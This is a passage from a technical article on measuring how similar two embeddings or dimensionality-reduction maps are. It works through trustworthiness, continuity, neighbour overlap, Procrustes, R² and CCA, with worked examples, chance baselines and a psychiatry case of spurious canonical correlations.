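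They formed 42,817 pairs from these maps. The two maps in a pair came from the same method and differed in only one respect: the random seed, one setting moved to its next value, or the amount of random noise in the word counts. The study therefore shows how stable each method is, not whether UMAP and t-SNE agree.

The researchers set k to 7. Trustworthiness, continuity and two related rank-based scores correlated almost perfectly across pairs, so they averaged the four. Their local similarity score is the average of that result, neighbour overlap and a variant of neighbour overlap that considers only the neighbours' categories. Their global score combines correlations between all pairwise distances in the two maps with a correlation between the distances separating the category centres. They left out the Procrustes distance because it has no fixed upper limit, though the Procrustes correlation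 r would have avoided that problem.

### How stable the maps were

When only the random seed changed, t-SNE preserved neighbourhoods by far the best. UMAP preserved the global layout best, with t-SNE second. Two runs of multidimensional scaling could differ considerably in which points were near each other.

When one setting changed, t-SNE was the most stable both locally and globally, and self-organising maps were the least. UMAP again kept its global layout much better than its neighbourhoods. This comparison excluded multidimensional scaling because its only setting was the maximum number of iterations, and it always converged within 200.

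Atzberger and colleagues note that these results contradict t-SNE's reputation for unstable layouts. They add that all their similarity scores ignore rotation, so a map rotated by 90° counts as unchanged.

The result for self-organising maps is hard to interpret for another reason. The grids had between 25 and 900 cells, so even the finest grid averaged about 21 newsgroup posts per cell. If all the posts in a cell sit at the same point, they are tied as each other's nearest neighbours, and the choice of seven among them is arbitrary.

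Noise in the word counts requires a different standard, because a good map should change when the data do. The researchers measured the similarity between the original and noisy word counts and the similarity between the two corresponding maps, then took the difference between these similarities. By this standard, t-SNE followed local changes best. But a small difference doesn't show that the map changed in the right places, because the data and the map could each lose a tenth of their neighbour pairs without losing the same ones.

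### The two formulas

Trustworthiness goes back to Venna and Kaski (2001), in *Neighborhood Preservation in Nonlinear Projection Methods*. Let N_X(i) be the list of point i's k nearest neighbours in X, and let r_X(i, j) be the rank of point j among i's neighbours in X, where the nearest has rank 1. Define N_Y and r_Y in the same way for Y. Then

trustworthiness = 1 − 2/(nk(2n − 3k − 1)) × Σ (r_X(i, j) − k), summed over all i and all j in N_Y(i) but not in N_X(i)

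continuity = 1 − 2/(nk(2n − 3k − 1)) × Σ (r_Y(i, j) − k), summed over all i and all j in N_X(i) but not in N_Y(i)

A point that enters the list in Y lowers trustworthiness by an amount that depends on how far outside the list it was in X. A point that leaves the list lowers continuity by an amount that depends on how far outside the list it is in Y.

The factor in front makes the worst possible score 0. In the worst case, each point's k neighbours in Y are the k farthest points in X, with ranks from n − 1 down to n − k. Subtracting k from each rank and adding the results gives k(2n − 3k − 1)/2 per point. Multiplying by n gives the largest possible sum, and the factor is its reciprocal.

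This works only if none of the k farthest points is also among the k nearest, which requires k to be less than n/2. With a larger k, the score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In the Python library scikit-learn, the function *sklearn.manifold.trustworthiness* raises an error in that case.

The five points from the section on neighbour overlap, of which only c moved, show the calculation. With k = 2, the penalties are:

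| Point | New neighbours in Y, with rank in X | Penalty | Lost neighbours, with rank in Y | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | d (3rd) | 1 | c (3rd) | 1 |
| b | d (3rd) | 1 | c (3rd) | 1 |
| c | d (4th), e (3rd) | 2 + 1 | a (4th), b (3rd) | 2 + 1 |
| d | c (4th) | 2 | b (3rd) | 1 |
| e | c (3rd) | 1 | b (3rd) | 1 |

The penalties for new neighbours add up to 8 and those for lost neighbours to 7. The factor is 2/(5 × 2 × 3), or 1/15, so trustworthiness is 1 − 8/15 = 0.47 and continuity is 1 − 7/15 = 0.53.

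### Telling the two apart

Verbal descriptions sometimes swap the two scores. *Manifold-aligned Neighbor Embedding* (Islam and Fleischer, 2022) describes trustworthiness as indicating how many of the nearest neighbours in the high-dimensional data remain neighbours in the map, which is continuity. Its formula, however, sums over neighbours in the map and takes the ranks from the original data, so it defines trustworthiness.

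Venna and Kaski's *Local multidimensional scaling with controlled tradeoff between trustworthiness and continuity* describes the two properties in words that match the formulas. In a trustworthy map, points that look close are close in the original data, while in a continuous map, points that are close in the original data also look close.

When a paper's wording is unclear, readers can identify the score from its formula. Trustworthiness sums over neighbours in the map, and continuity sums over neighbours in the source. In both cases, the rank must come from the other embedding. A point's k nearest neighbours all have ranks of at most k in the embedding where they were found, so using those ranks would never give a positive penalty.

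### Exchanging the embeddings

Swapping X and Y in the formula for trustworthiness gives the formula for continuity. Scikit-learn has a function only for trustworthiness, but an analyst can compute continuity by calling that function with the two tables in reverse order.

In *How to Evaluate Dimensionality Reduction?*, Lueks, Mokbel and colleagues (2011) use a table called the co-ranking matrix, which shows the symmetry. The entry in row p and column q counts the pairs of points in which one is the other's p-th neighbour in X and its q-th neighbour in Y. If the embeddings agree perfectly, all the counts lie on the diagonal. Neighbours that rank closer in Y than in X are counted on one side of the diagonal, and those that rank farther away are counted on the other. Trustworthiness depends on one side and continuity on the other, so the two measures trade places when the embeddings are exchanged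 and the table flips across its diagonal.

When a map is compared with its source, the source is taken as correct, so the two scores measure different kinds of error in the map. Venna, Peltonen and colleagues (2010), in *Information Retrieval Perspective to Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction for Data Visualization*, illustrate the difference with two flat maps of a sphere. Cutting the sphere open and folding it out creates few false neighbours but separates points on either side of the cut. Squashing it flat keeps nearly all true neighbours together but puts opposite sides of the sphere on top of each other.

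When comparing two training runs or two seeds, the choice of X is arbitrary, and reporting only trustworthiness would make the result depend on it. Suppose 12 points are evenly spaced around a ring in one embedding and along a line in the other, in the same order, as if the ring had been cut open. With k = 2, only the two end points of the line have different nearest-neighbour lists in the two embeddings. Each end point gains a neighbour that was just outside its list on the ring and loses one that is now at the far end of the line, where it ranks eleventh by distance. With the ring as X, trustworthiness is 0.98 or 0.99, depending on how the software breaks ties, and continuity is 0.91. With the line as X, the two values swap.

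Both lists have k entries, so the number of new neighbours always equals the number of lost ones, and neighbour overlap is the same in either direction. Trustworthiness and continuity differ only because new and lost neighbours can lie at different distances outside the list.

The choice of measure can change which method looks best. Venna and colleagues tested several methods on 698 computer-generated faces, counting faces with similar pose and lighting as true neighbours. Their own method, NeRV, had the highest trustworthiness, while Isomap and maximum variance unfolding, two methods designed to unfold curved surfaces, had the highest continuity. The near-perfect correlation in the text-map study probably arose because both maps in each pair came from the same method, so neither was likely to be more torn or squashed than the other.

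### Near misses and distant intruders

Suppose a point has 999 possible neighbours and k is 10. The largest possible penalty for that point is 9,845.

- If all ten neighbours in Y ranked 11th to 20th in X, the penalties are 1, 2 and so on up to 10. They add up to 55, so the point's trustworthiness is 0.994. Its neighbour overlap is 0.
- If nine neighbours stay on the list and the tenth is the farthest point in X, the penalty is 989 and the trustworthiness is 0.90. The neighbour overlap is 0.9.

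Neighbour overlap and trustworthiness therefore rank these two cases in opposite order. Trustworthiness probably gives the more useful ranking for someone browsing a map of documents, since the 15th most similar document is a reasonable neighbour, unlike an unrelated one. Overlap may matter more for a search system that returns exactly ten results.

Neither score penalises changes of order within the list. Lueks and colleagues criticise overlap because it counts a fall from k-th place to the next as an error but not a fall from first place to k-th. They propose separate settings for how large a change in rank to tolerate and how far down the ranking to look. Rank weighting gives a fall of one place past the boundary a penalty of only 1, but it still ignores falls within the list. Lueks and colleagues also suggest colouring each point by its contribution to the score, which shows whether the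 errors are spread evenly or come from one region.

### What unrelated embeddings score

If Y has no relation to X, a neighbour in Y is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n − 1 in X. Ranks up to k cost nothing, and a higher rank r costs r − k. The average penalty per neighbour is therefore

(1 + 2 + … + (n − 1 − k)) / (n − 1) = (n − 1 − k)(n − k) / (2(n − 1)).

There are nk neighbours in all. Multiplying by nk and by the factor in the formula gives the chance baseline:

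1 − (n − 1 − k)(n − k) / ((n − 1)(2n − 3k − 1))

Continuity has the same baseline, which is 0.52 for n = 100 and k = 10 and close to 0.5 whenever k is small compared with n. For large n, it does not exceed 0.56 for any permitted k. A trustworthiness of 0.9 with 100 points and ten neighbours is about 79% of the way from chance to a perfect match. The five-point example above had scores of 0.47 and 0.53 against a baseline of 0.50, so neither score indicates any agreement.

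Clusters can raise the scores much further. Suppose two maps both divide n points into the same well-separated clusters of m points each, but the order within each cluster is random. A neighbour's rank then lies between 1 and m − 1, and the expected score is

1 − (m − 1 − k)(m − k) / ((m − 1)(2n − 3k − 1)).

Scikit-learn's documentation gives an example with 100 artificial points in three clusters, reduced from ten dimensions to two. The trustworthiness at k = 5 is 0.92. A random map would score 0.51, but a map with the right clusters and random positions inside them would score about 0.87.

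The effect is stronger in large collections. If the newsgroup posts formed 20 separate clusters of equal size, two maps that agreed only on the clusters would score 0.975 on both trustworthiness and continuity at k = 7, but their neighbour overlap would be only 0.007. Differences in the local similarity score of Atzberger and colleagues may therefore come mainly from its other two components, the overlap and the match in categories. An analyst can obtain a suitable baseline for real data by shuffling the documents within each category and recomputing the scores.

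Jeon, Ko and colleagues (2021) found that trustworthiness and continuity fail to measure how well a map preserves relations between clusters, and proposed two measures for that purpose, Steadiness and Cohesiveness.

### Two trustworthy maps can still disagree

Islam and Fleischer split 60,000 pictures of clothing into two sets of 35,000, with 10,000 pictures in both, and mapped each set in three ways. Trustworthiness was between 0.977 and 0.978 for every map, so it did not indicate how closely the two maps made by each method agreed. The Procrustes distance between the two positions of the shared pictures was 0.0323 when they ran UMAP on each set separately, 0.0013 with a version of UMAP that aligns the maps, and 0 with their own method, which forces shared pictures into the same position.

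Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LambdaLens*, used both kinds of measure to study one setting, λ, in a variant of t-SNE that maps networks such as papers linked by citations. λ changes the weight of each link before the layout begins. They tried 16 values of λ on each network, with the same seed and starting positions. They then aligned the layouts by the best rotation or reflection, without rescaling, and divided the remaining distance by the size of the reference layout.

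The average distance between layouts with different values of λ was 0.854 for Cora, 0.760 for Citeseer and 0.193 for PubMed, all citation networks. It was 0.095 for a network of handwritten digits. Random starting positions alone caused differences of roughly 0.17 to 0.27, so on PubMed and the digits, changing λ moved the points no more than changing the starting positions might.

The researchers mostly judged whether a move was an improvement by using versions of trustworthiness and continuity that consider class labels instead of individual neighbours. On Cora, the two measures' combined score rose from 0.922 at λ = 1 to 0.966 at λ = 20 and then declined. On the digits, it varied by a few thousandths. The Procrustes distance shows that Cora's layout depends heavily on λ, but choosing a value requires the label score.

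On a network of physicists linked by joint papers, four methods had ordinary trustworthiness scores (k = 15) between 0.594 and 0.622, and a fifth, PHATE, scored 0.509. The chance baseline is 0.50, so the highest score was only about a quarter of the way from chance to a perfect score, and PHATE was barely above chance.

The source distances may be part of the problem. Wang and colleagues represented each physicist by a row of the table of links. Two people with few co-authors have similar rows even if they have no co-author in common, so strangers may rank as close neighbours. A layout that keeps collaborators together could then receive a low score.

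## One small map altered in four ways and scored by every measure

With real data, nobody knows exactly how two embeddings differ, so it is hard to judge which score describes the difference best. Artificial maps avoid this problem because the analyst chooses the alteration and can work out every score by hand. Two small maps are enough:

- The grid has 100 points in ten rows and ten columns, one unit apart.
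- The cluster map has 80 points in four clusters of 20. The cluster centres lie at the corners of a square, at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the points of each cluster fill a disk of radius 0.1 evenly.

X is the original map and Y the altered one.

### Rotated and enlarged

Suppose the analyst rotates the cluster map by 30° and doubles its size. The Procrustes correlation r is 1 because the fit undoes both changes. R² and both canonical correlations are 1 because rotation and enlargement together are a linear transformation. Every point keeps its neighbours in the same order, so neighbour overlap, trustworthiness and continuity are also 1.

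The exception is a Procrustes distance that keeps the scale. After the fitted rotation, each point of Y is still twice as far from the centre as its partner in X, so the gap between them equals the partner's distance from the centre. The squared gaps add up to ‖X‖², and dividing by ‖X‖² gives a distance of 1, the same as if all of Y's points sat at the centre. Dividing by ‖Y‖² instead gives 0.25.

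### One axis squashed

Now suppose the analyst squashes the grid to a tenth of its height. If each column of X has variance 1, the columns of Y have variances 1 and 0.01. The table of products XᵀY, divided by the number of points, has 1 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its singular values are 1 and 0.1. The sizes of the two maps are √2 and √1.01 on the same scale, which gives

r = (1 + 0.1) / √(2 × 1.01) = 0.77,

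and r² is 0.60. R² is 1 in both directions because multiplying the squashed column by ten restores it exactly. Both canonical correlations are 1 for the same reason.

The neighbour lists do change. In X, the four nearest neighbours of an interior point are one step to the left, right, above and below. In Y, a vertical step is only 0.1 long, so the nearest four are the points one and two steps above and below. The two lists share two of four points, an overlap of 0.5. For most points in the top and bottom rows, the lists share only one point, which lowers the grid's average overlap to about 0.46.

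Trustworthiness and continuity barely change. For a point in the middle, the two new neighbours rank between 9th and 12th in X, and the two lost ones rank 10th and 11th in Y, just after the other points in its column. The penalties total about 13 for each measure, out of a possible 374. Over the whole grid, trustworthiness is 0.95 and continuity is 0.96.

A regular grid also has many tied distances. For example, an edge point's fourth neighbour could be either of two equally distant points. If the software breaks ties at random, even an exact copy of the grid has an expected overlap of 0.955 instead of 1.

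Overlap at k = 4 is also a poor guide to how far the axis has shrunk. For points away from the edge, it stays at 1 while the grid is more than half its original height. Below half, it is 0.5 whether the grid is at 40% of its original height or 1%. The Procrustes correlation falls gradually, from 0.95 at half the original height to 0.77 at a tenth.

Zhang, Ren and Zhang (2011), in *A new embedding quality assessment method for manifold learning*, used a milder example to argue that existing measures fail when a method rescales its axes. They scattered 100 points over a rectangle twice as wide as it was high, then rescaled the axes to equal variance. Six of the ten points nearest the origin stayed among the nearest ten, and the Procrustes distance was 0.8054. Most of that distance came from a difference in size, because the measure keeps the scale and the rescaled map was about a ninth the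 size of the original. The scaling factors they print imply an r of 0.94, so the distance with a free scale would be 0.11.

### Two clusters exchanged

Swapping the two clusters on the right of the cluster map, while keeping each point's position relative to its cluster's centre, barely changes the horizontal coordinates. The vertical coordinates change sign on the right but not on the left, so the products of old and new vertical coordinates cancel out. Ignoring the small scatter within the clusters, the singular values are 1 and 0, and r is 1/√(2 × 2), or 0.50.

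X predicts the horizontal coordinate of Y perfectly and the vertical one not at all, so R² is 0.50. R² is also 0.50 when predicting X from Y. The canonical correlations are 1 and 0.

The exchange doesn't affect the neighbour scores. For any k up to 19, each point's neighbour list contains only members of its own cluster, so overlap, trustworthiness and continuity are all 1.

The value of r depends on which clusters are swapped. Swapping two diagonally opposite clusters turns the layout into its mirror image, so r is 0.998 if the fit allows reflections and about 0 if it doesn't. Four clusters can occupy the corners in 24 ways. Eight of these are rotations or reflections of the original square and give an r close to 1, while the other 16 give 0.50. If two training runs placed four such clusters at random, r would be close to 1 a third of the time.

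Ferrand and colleagues report a real case in which a map preserved neighbourhoods but got the overall shape wrong. In their second experiment, a pedestrian walked around a building for 20 minutes. UMAP's chart of the radio measurements had a trustworthiness of 0.975 and a continuity of 0.972 but did not show the circular path. After the Procrustes fit, the remaining mean squared distance was 72.3 for UMAP, against 29.2 and 39.9 for the two variants of the researchers' own method, which did show the path. A better Procrustes score doesn't guarantee the right overall shape, though, because multidimensional scaling also missed the path and its remaining distance was 34.7, lower than that of one of the two variants.

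### Points shuffled inside clusters

The next alteration leaves the clusters where they are and shuffles the 20 points within each one. The positions of the centres contribute a variance of 1 to each coordinate, and the scatter within the clusters contributes 0.0025. The shuffle removes only the agreement in the scatter, so each coordinate of Y still correlates with its original at about 1/1.0025, or 0.998. r and both canonical correlations have the same value, and R² is its square, 0.995.

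With k = 5, a point's neighbours in Y are a random choice from the 19 other members of its cluster, so the expected overlap is 5/19, or 0.26. The expected trustworthiness, from the formula for clusters with random interiors, is

1 − (14 × 15) / (19 × 144) = 0.92,

and the expected continuity is the same.

If the clusters had a radius of 0.5 instead of 0.1, r would fall to about 0.94 because the scatter would account for more of the variance. The neighbour scores would stay the same, since the clusters would still not mix.

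Telea (2025) shows a similar pattern in a t-SNE map that his team altered to get misleadingly high quality scores. Trustworthiness fell only from 0.99 to 0.98 and continuity from 0.99 to 0.97, but the Jaccard version of neighbour overlap fell from 0.37 to 0.13.

### The scores side by side

The neighbour scores in the table use k = 4 for the grid and k = 5 for the cluster map.

| Measure | Rotated and doubled | One axis squashed | Two clusters exchanged | Points shuffled inside clusters |
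|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes correlation r | 1 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.998 |
| Procrustes distance, scale kept (0 is a perfect match) | 1 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.005 |
| Regression R², either direction | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| Canonical correlations | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.998 and 0.998 |
| Neighbour overlap | 1 | 0.46 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Trustworthiness | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Continuity | 1 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.92 |

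No single score clearly separates all four alterations. R² and the canonical correlations are perfect for the squashed grid, and the neighbour scores are perfect for the exchanged clusters. The Procrustes correlation is almost perfect for the shuffled clusters. The distance that keeps the scale is 1 for both a harmless enlargement and the exchanged clusters.

The Procrustes correlation and neighbour overlap together distinguish the four alterations. Both are high for the rotated map and low for the squashed grid. Only the correlation is low for the exchanged clusters, and only overlap is low for the shuffled clusters. But both scores would also be low for two unrelated maps, so an analyst also needs a linear fit, scored by R² or the canonical correlations, to recognise the squashed grid as a stretched copy of the original.

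Trustworthiness could replace overlap in this set, but its values are harder to interpret. All four altered maps score above 0.9, so an analyst who used 0.9 as a pass mark would accept them all.

Adding more scores from the same family can make an evaluation worse. Bae, Jeon and Seo (2025) warn in *Metric Design != Metric Behavior* that an evaluation can become biased if its measures are highly correlated. If an analyst averaged overlap, trustworthiness, continuity and r, the map with exchanged clusters would score 0.88, because the exchange doesn't affect three of the four scores. Telea recommends grouping scores by how strongly they correlate across many maps and choosing one from each group, as his team did with 17 scores.

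However, which measures group together depends on the maps tested. Trustworthiness and continuity are almost equal throughout the table, but they were 0.98 and 0.91 for the 12-point ring cut open into a line. R² and r agree closely on the exchanged and shuffled clusters and differ only on the squashed grid, so an analyst who tested only cluster maps might wrongly drop R² or r as redundant.

Even a well-chosen set of scores can miss a problem. In *Necessary but not Sufficient*, Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2025) compare quality scores to summary statistics and conclude that the scores can't be the only test of whether a map's visual patterns are accurate. They also found that a misleading map can get a good score more easily on some measures than on others.

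Steadiness and Cohesiveness, the two scores that Jeon and colleagues proposed, may help with exchanged clusters. According to *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots* (2026), these scores apply the approach of trustworthiness and continuity to clusters.

### Overlap at every k

Neighbour overlap is more informative when plotted as a curve over every k. For the exchanged clusters, the curve stays at 1 up to k = 19 and then falls. At k = 59, each neighbour list contains the rest of the point's own cluster and the two adjacent clusters. The exchange replaced one of those two, so the lists share 39 of 59 points, an overlap of 0.66, which is below the chance baseline of 0.75.

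For the shuffled clusters, the curve rises in proportion to k, from 0.05 at k = 1 to 1 at k = 19. It is 1 again at k = 59, since the clusters themselves haven't moved. For the squashed grid, the overlap of points away from the edge falls from 0.5 at k = 4 to 0.25 at k = 8. The eight nearest neighbours of these points surround them in X but all lie in their own column in Y. The curves therefore differ for all four alterations.

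Because the chance baseline rises with k, *Perplexity-free Parametric t-SNE* (2020) rescales the overlap so that chance is 0 and a perfect match is 1 at every k. On this scale, the exchanged clusters score −0.34 at k = 59. The area under the curve combines the scores into a single number, weighting each k by 1/k. With 80 points, k from 1 to 19 accounts for about 72% of the weight, so the exchanged clusters would still score well.

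Lueks and colleagues describe a summary that measures local and global agreement separately. It splits the curve at the k where overlap most exceeds the chance baseline and averages each part. For the shuffled clusters, the split is at k = 19, where the lists first cover the whole cluster, and the local average is 0.53.

An analyst can also choose the weights to suit the task. France and Akkucuk (2019), in *A Review, Framework and R toolkit for Exploring, Evaluating, and Comparing Visualizations*, consider a company looking for its closest competitors on a map of brands. They give full weight to values of k up to about a third of the number of points, then reduce the weight to zero over the next third.

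They also plotted curves for flat maps of a Swiss roll, a rolled-up sheet of 1,000 points. The curve for locally linear embedding (LLE), which is designed to preserve each point's position relative to its neighbours, dropped quickly almost to chance after k = 100. A version of multidimensional scaling that uses only short distances scored higher than principal component analysis at very small k but lower at larger k.

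A curve can also exaggerate a small change. Lueks and colleagues take a row of 20 evenly spaced points and swap them in pairs. No neighbour's rank changes by more than four places, but the overlap stays below 1 even when k is 5 or more, because some points always move into or out of the list of k nearest neighbours.

### Procrustes within neighbourhoods

Goldberg and Ritov (2008), in *Local Procrustes for Manifold Embedding*, fit a separate Procrustes map to each neighbourhood. For each point, they take its k nearest neighbours in X and the same points in Y, then find the shift and rotation or reflection that best align the two sets. The score is the remaining squared distance divided by the squared size of the neighbourhood in X, averaged over all points. A perfect match scores 0. A second version also fits a scale factor to each neighbourhood.

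With a free scale, the local Procrustes score is 0 for the rotated map and for the exchanged clusters, because every neighbourhood keeps its shape. It is about two thirds for the shuffled clusters at k = 5. For points away from the edge of the squashed grid, it is 0.40, the same as 1 − r² for the whole grid. These results resemble those for neighbour overlap, but local Procrustes also detects milder squashing. If the grid keeps 60% of its height, overlap at k = 4 is still 1 away from the edge, while the local Procrustes score is 0.06.

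Letting the scale vary can change the result. Goldberg and Ritov used five methods to flatten a sample of points from a hemisphere. For LLE and local tangent space alignment, which both normalise their output, the scores were 0.60 and 0.93 with the scale kept, but 0.00 and 0.04 with the scale free to vary.

A failed map can also get a good local score. Goldberg and Ritov's fast method collapsed a cylinder and lost its ring shape but scored 0.01 with a free scale (lower is better). Isomap kept the ring and scored 0.25. Goldberg and Ritov note that their measure reflects only local quality, and suggest adding a penalty for maps that place distant points close together.

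Zhang and colleagues relax the local fit further by letting it stretch each axis separately, so the squashed grid would count as a perfect match. Goldberg and Ritov considered allowing any linear map in each neighbourhood but were unsure what such a score would measure. At k = 3 the score would measure almost nothing, because a linear map with a shift can carry any triangle onto any other.

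## Few points and many dimensions: correlations of 0.99 that fell to about zero

In the plane, a linear map with a shift has six adjustable numbers, as many as a triangle has coordinates, so it can fit any triangle perfectly. The same problem arises in larger datasets when the number of dimensions is close to the number of points. Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019) describe a case from psychiatry in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*.

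In 2017, Drysdale and colleagues had used CCA to relate depressed patients' brain scans to their symptoms. They placed the patients on a plane, using the first two canonical directions in the scan data as axes, and divided them into four subtypes. The subtypes helped to predict who would respond to magnetic stimulation of the brain. Dinga and colleagues followed the same procedure with 187 Dutch patients who had depression, an anxiety disorder or both:

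1. Correlate the activity of every pair of brain regions, which gives 37,675 usable connections per patient.
2. Keep the 150 connections that correlate most strongly with any of 17 symptoms.
3. Run CCA on the 150 connections and the 17 symptoms.

The first two canonical correlations were 0.99 and 0.97 (the paper's discussion gives the second as 0.98). The researchers shuffled the patients' symptoms 1,999 times and repeated steps 2 and 3 after each shuffle. Correlations this high were common in the shuffled data, with p-values of 0.64 and 0.99.

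They also used ten-fold cross-validation, selecting the connections and fitting the CCA on nine tenths of the patients, then testing the result on the remaining tenth. The average correlations fell to 0.07 and −0.07. With about 19 patients in each test group, chance alone moves such an average by about 0.07 in either direction.

The two-dimensional map was no more reliable. The patients seemed to form three clusters, but points drawn from a single Gaussian cloud often looked just as clustered. Leaving out one patient changed the canonical directions dramatically.

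Dinga and colleagues blame two features of the procedure. First, it had only about 1.3 subjects per variable, where introductory texts recommend between 10 and 42. Their own data had 1.1, counting both symptoms and connections. Second, the procedure chose the connections using the symptoms. If the symptoms were unrelated to one another and to every connection, the best 150 of 37,675 connections would still each correlate with some symptom at about 0.27 or more. A standard significance test that ignored this selection gave p < 0.0001 for the same data.

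The new result doesn't prove that the original subtypes arose by chance. The Dutch patients were more varied, and 30% of them were not actively depressed when scanned. Drysdale and colleagues had also used scans alone to assign 92 more patients to the subtypes, and these patients' symptom profiles resembled those of the first group. Dinga and colleagues accept this as indirect evidence of some relation between scans and symptoms. But a calculation of the chance baseline shows that a canonical correlation of 0.99 adds nothing to that evidence.

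### Chance baselines for regression and CCA

Let X and Y be independent clouds of n points, with every coordinate drawn independently from a normal distribution. After centring, each column is a list of n numbers that add up to zero, so it lies in a space of only n − 1 dimensions.

Regression splits a column of Y into a part that the d columns of X can reproduce and a remainder. The columns of X span d of the n − 1 directions. Since Y is unrelated to X, its squared length is spread evenly over all of them on average, and the expected score is

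R² = d/(n − 1).

*Inferring independent sets of Gaussian variables after thresholding correlations* (2022) gives the full distribution of R² for a single target column. It is a Beta distribution, which for 21 points and five predictors has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.13, so one sample could easily reach 0.4 by chance.

For CCA, it helps to think of angles. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, describe the canonical correlations as the cosines of the angles between two subspaces, one spanned by the p columns of X and the other by the q columns of Y. Each of the q directions in Y's subspace has an expected share of p/(n − 1) of its squared length inside X's subspace. Adding up these shares gives the expected sum of the squared canonical correlations:

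ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … = pq/(n − 1).

If both embeddings have d dimensions, the mean squared correlation is d/(n − 1), the same as the regression baseline. Neither average depends on the Gaussian assumption, because averaging over all possible shuffles of the rows of Y gives exactly the same values for any data with linearly independent columns.

Some canonical correlations must equal 1 once p + q exceeds n − 1. The two subspaces then share at least p + q − (n − 1) directions, just as two planes through the origin of three-dimensional space always share a line, and each shared direction gives a correlation of 1.

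Below that limit, the largest correlation can still be very high. In 1980 Wachter worked out how the squared canonical correlations of unrelated data spread out when n, p and q are all large. *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) gives the upper edge of that spread. With a = p/(n − 1), b = q/(n − 1) and a + b below 1, the largest canonical correlation is close to

√(a(1 − b)) + √(b(1 − a)).

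For 187 patients, 150 connections and 17 symptoms, the formula gives 0.99, so unrelated Gaussian data of the same size would produce the observed correlation even without the preselection. The formula also gives 0.99 for the original study's 220 patients, 178 connections and 17 symptoms.

### Rigid maps inflate too, more slowly

A Procrustes fit has less freedom, but its best rotation also exploits accidental matches. Suppose both clouds have d dimensions and d is much smaller than n. Each entry of XᵀY is a sum of n products with random signs, so its typical size is √n. The d singular values of such a table average about 0.85√(dn), where 0.85 is 8/(3π). Their sum is divided by ‖X‖ ‖Y‖, which is about nd, and so

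r ≈ 0.85√(d/n).

For two-dimensional maps, this gives 0.33 with 13 points and 0.17 with 50, slightly below Borg and Mair's simulated averages.

As d grows, r rises more slowly than this formula suggests and is about 0.75 at d = n. For larger d, it is roughly 1 − n/(4d), so two unrelated sets of 100 points in 512 dimensions would have an r of about 0.95. In very many dimensions, randomly drawn points are all nearly the same distance apart, so two such clouds have almost the same shape, and a rotation can closely match them however the points are paired.

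The table gives approximate baselines for 21 points. All the formulas use n − 1 = 20 because the data are centred. The Procrustes column uses the large-n limit for each ratio of d to n − 1, because the simple square-root formula gives values that are too high for 10 and 15 dimensions.

| Dimensions of each embedding | Regression R² and mean squared canonical correlation | Largest canonical correlation (Wachter's edge) | Procrustes r | r² |
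|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 1 (ten of the 15 correlations) | 0.67 | 0.45 |

The fair comparison is between R² for an unrestricted linear map and r² for a rigid motion with scaling, since both are shares of variance. On pure noise in 15 dimensions, R² is 0.75 and r² is about 0.45. In 20 dimensions, the linear map fits the noise perfectly, but r² is only 0.56.

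Wachter's edge is a poor estimate of the typical largest correlation between unrelated data when there are few dimensions. A correction in *Approximate null distribution of the largest root in multivariate analysis* (2010) puts that typical value for 21 points at about 0.41 in two dimensions and 0.78 in five. The largest correlation seldom exceeds the edge by much, so the edge is more useful as an approximate upper limit.

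Most of this inflation disappears when there are many points and few dimensions. For 500 independent points in two dimensions, the expected R² is 0.004, r is about 0.05 and the largest canonical correlation is about 0.08, so the flexibility of the fit contributes almost nothing to a score of 0.8. The rat embeddings from CEBRA, with 200 bins and three dimensions, would have an R² baseline of only 0.015 if the bins were independent. Neighbouring bins are not independent, and the next section deals with that problem. The inflation does not affect neighbour overlap, whose baseline is k/(n − 1).

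### When the score no longer depends on the data

Kornblith and colleagues base their first objection to full linear invariance on a theorem about embeddings with at least as many columns as rows. If two such embeddings, X and Y, each have n linearly independent rows, then any score that is unchanged by invertible linear transformations of its first embedding must give X and Y the same result against any third embedding Z.

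To prove this, we can add rows to X and Y to make square, invertible tables X′ and Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible and satisfies X′A = Y′. The same holds for the original rows, so XA = Y. Since A doesn't affect the score, comparing X with Y gives the same score as comparing X with itself. Centring removes one dimension, so for centred data the problem starts at n − 1 columns.

The theorem covers every score with this invariance. It doesn't cover Procrustes, which can still distinguish the two embeddings even though its chance baseline is high. Kornblith and colleagues point out that some convolutional networks have layers with more units than there were training examples, and it would be odd if comparing two such layers required more examples than training the networks did.

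Recording too few neurons causes the opposite error, a score that is too low. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) kept the set of stimuli fixed and reduced the number of neurons sampled from a larger population. Linear CKA and a truncated form of CCA then both underestimated the similarity of the full populations, because the sample's main directions differed from the population's. A brain recording with few stimuli and few neurons therefore has one bias that raises the score and another that lowers it, and there is no reason to expect the two to cancel.

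### Sample size as a predictor of published results

If chance contributes much of a canonical correlation, studies with fewer samples per variable should report higher correlations. Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024), in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, collected 100 CCAs from 31 publications that related brain images to behaviour. Although the studies used different kinds of scans and behavioural measures, the number of samples per variable, counting both brain and behavioural variables, alone predicted the reported correlation with an R² of 0.83.

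Wachter's edge gives a similar curve. When both sets have the same number of variables, the largest correlation between unrelated data is near 0.87 with two samples per variable, 0.60 with five, 0.44 with ten and 0.20 with fifty. Helmer and colleagues put the typical sample size in this literature at about five samples per variable, so a correlation of 0.6 reported by a typical study could be entirely due to chance.

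Helmer and colleagues compared the results with simulations and found most of the 100 relations compatible with true correlations anywhere from about 0.5 down to 0, so they weren't necessarily all spurious. They add that researchers may have tried several analyses and reported the one with the highest correlation, which would raise the published values further.

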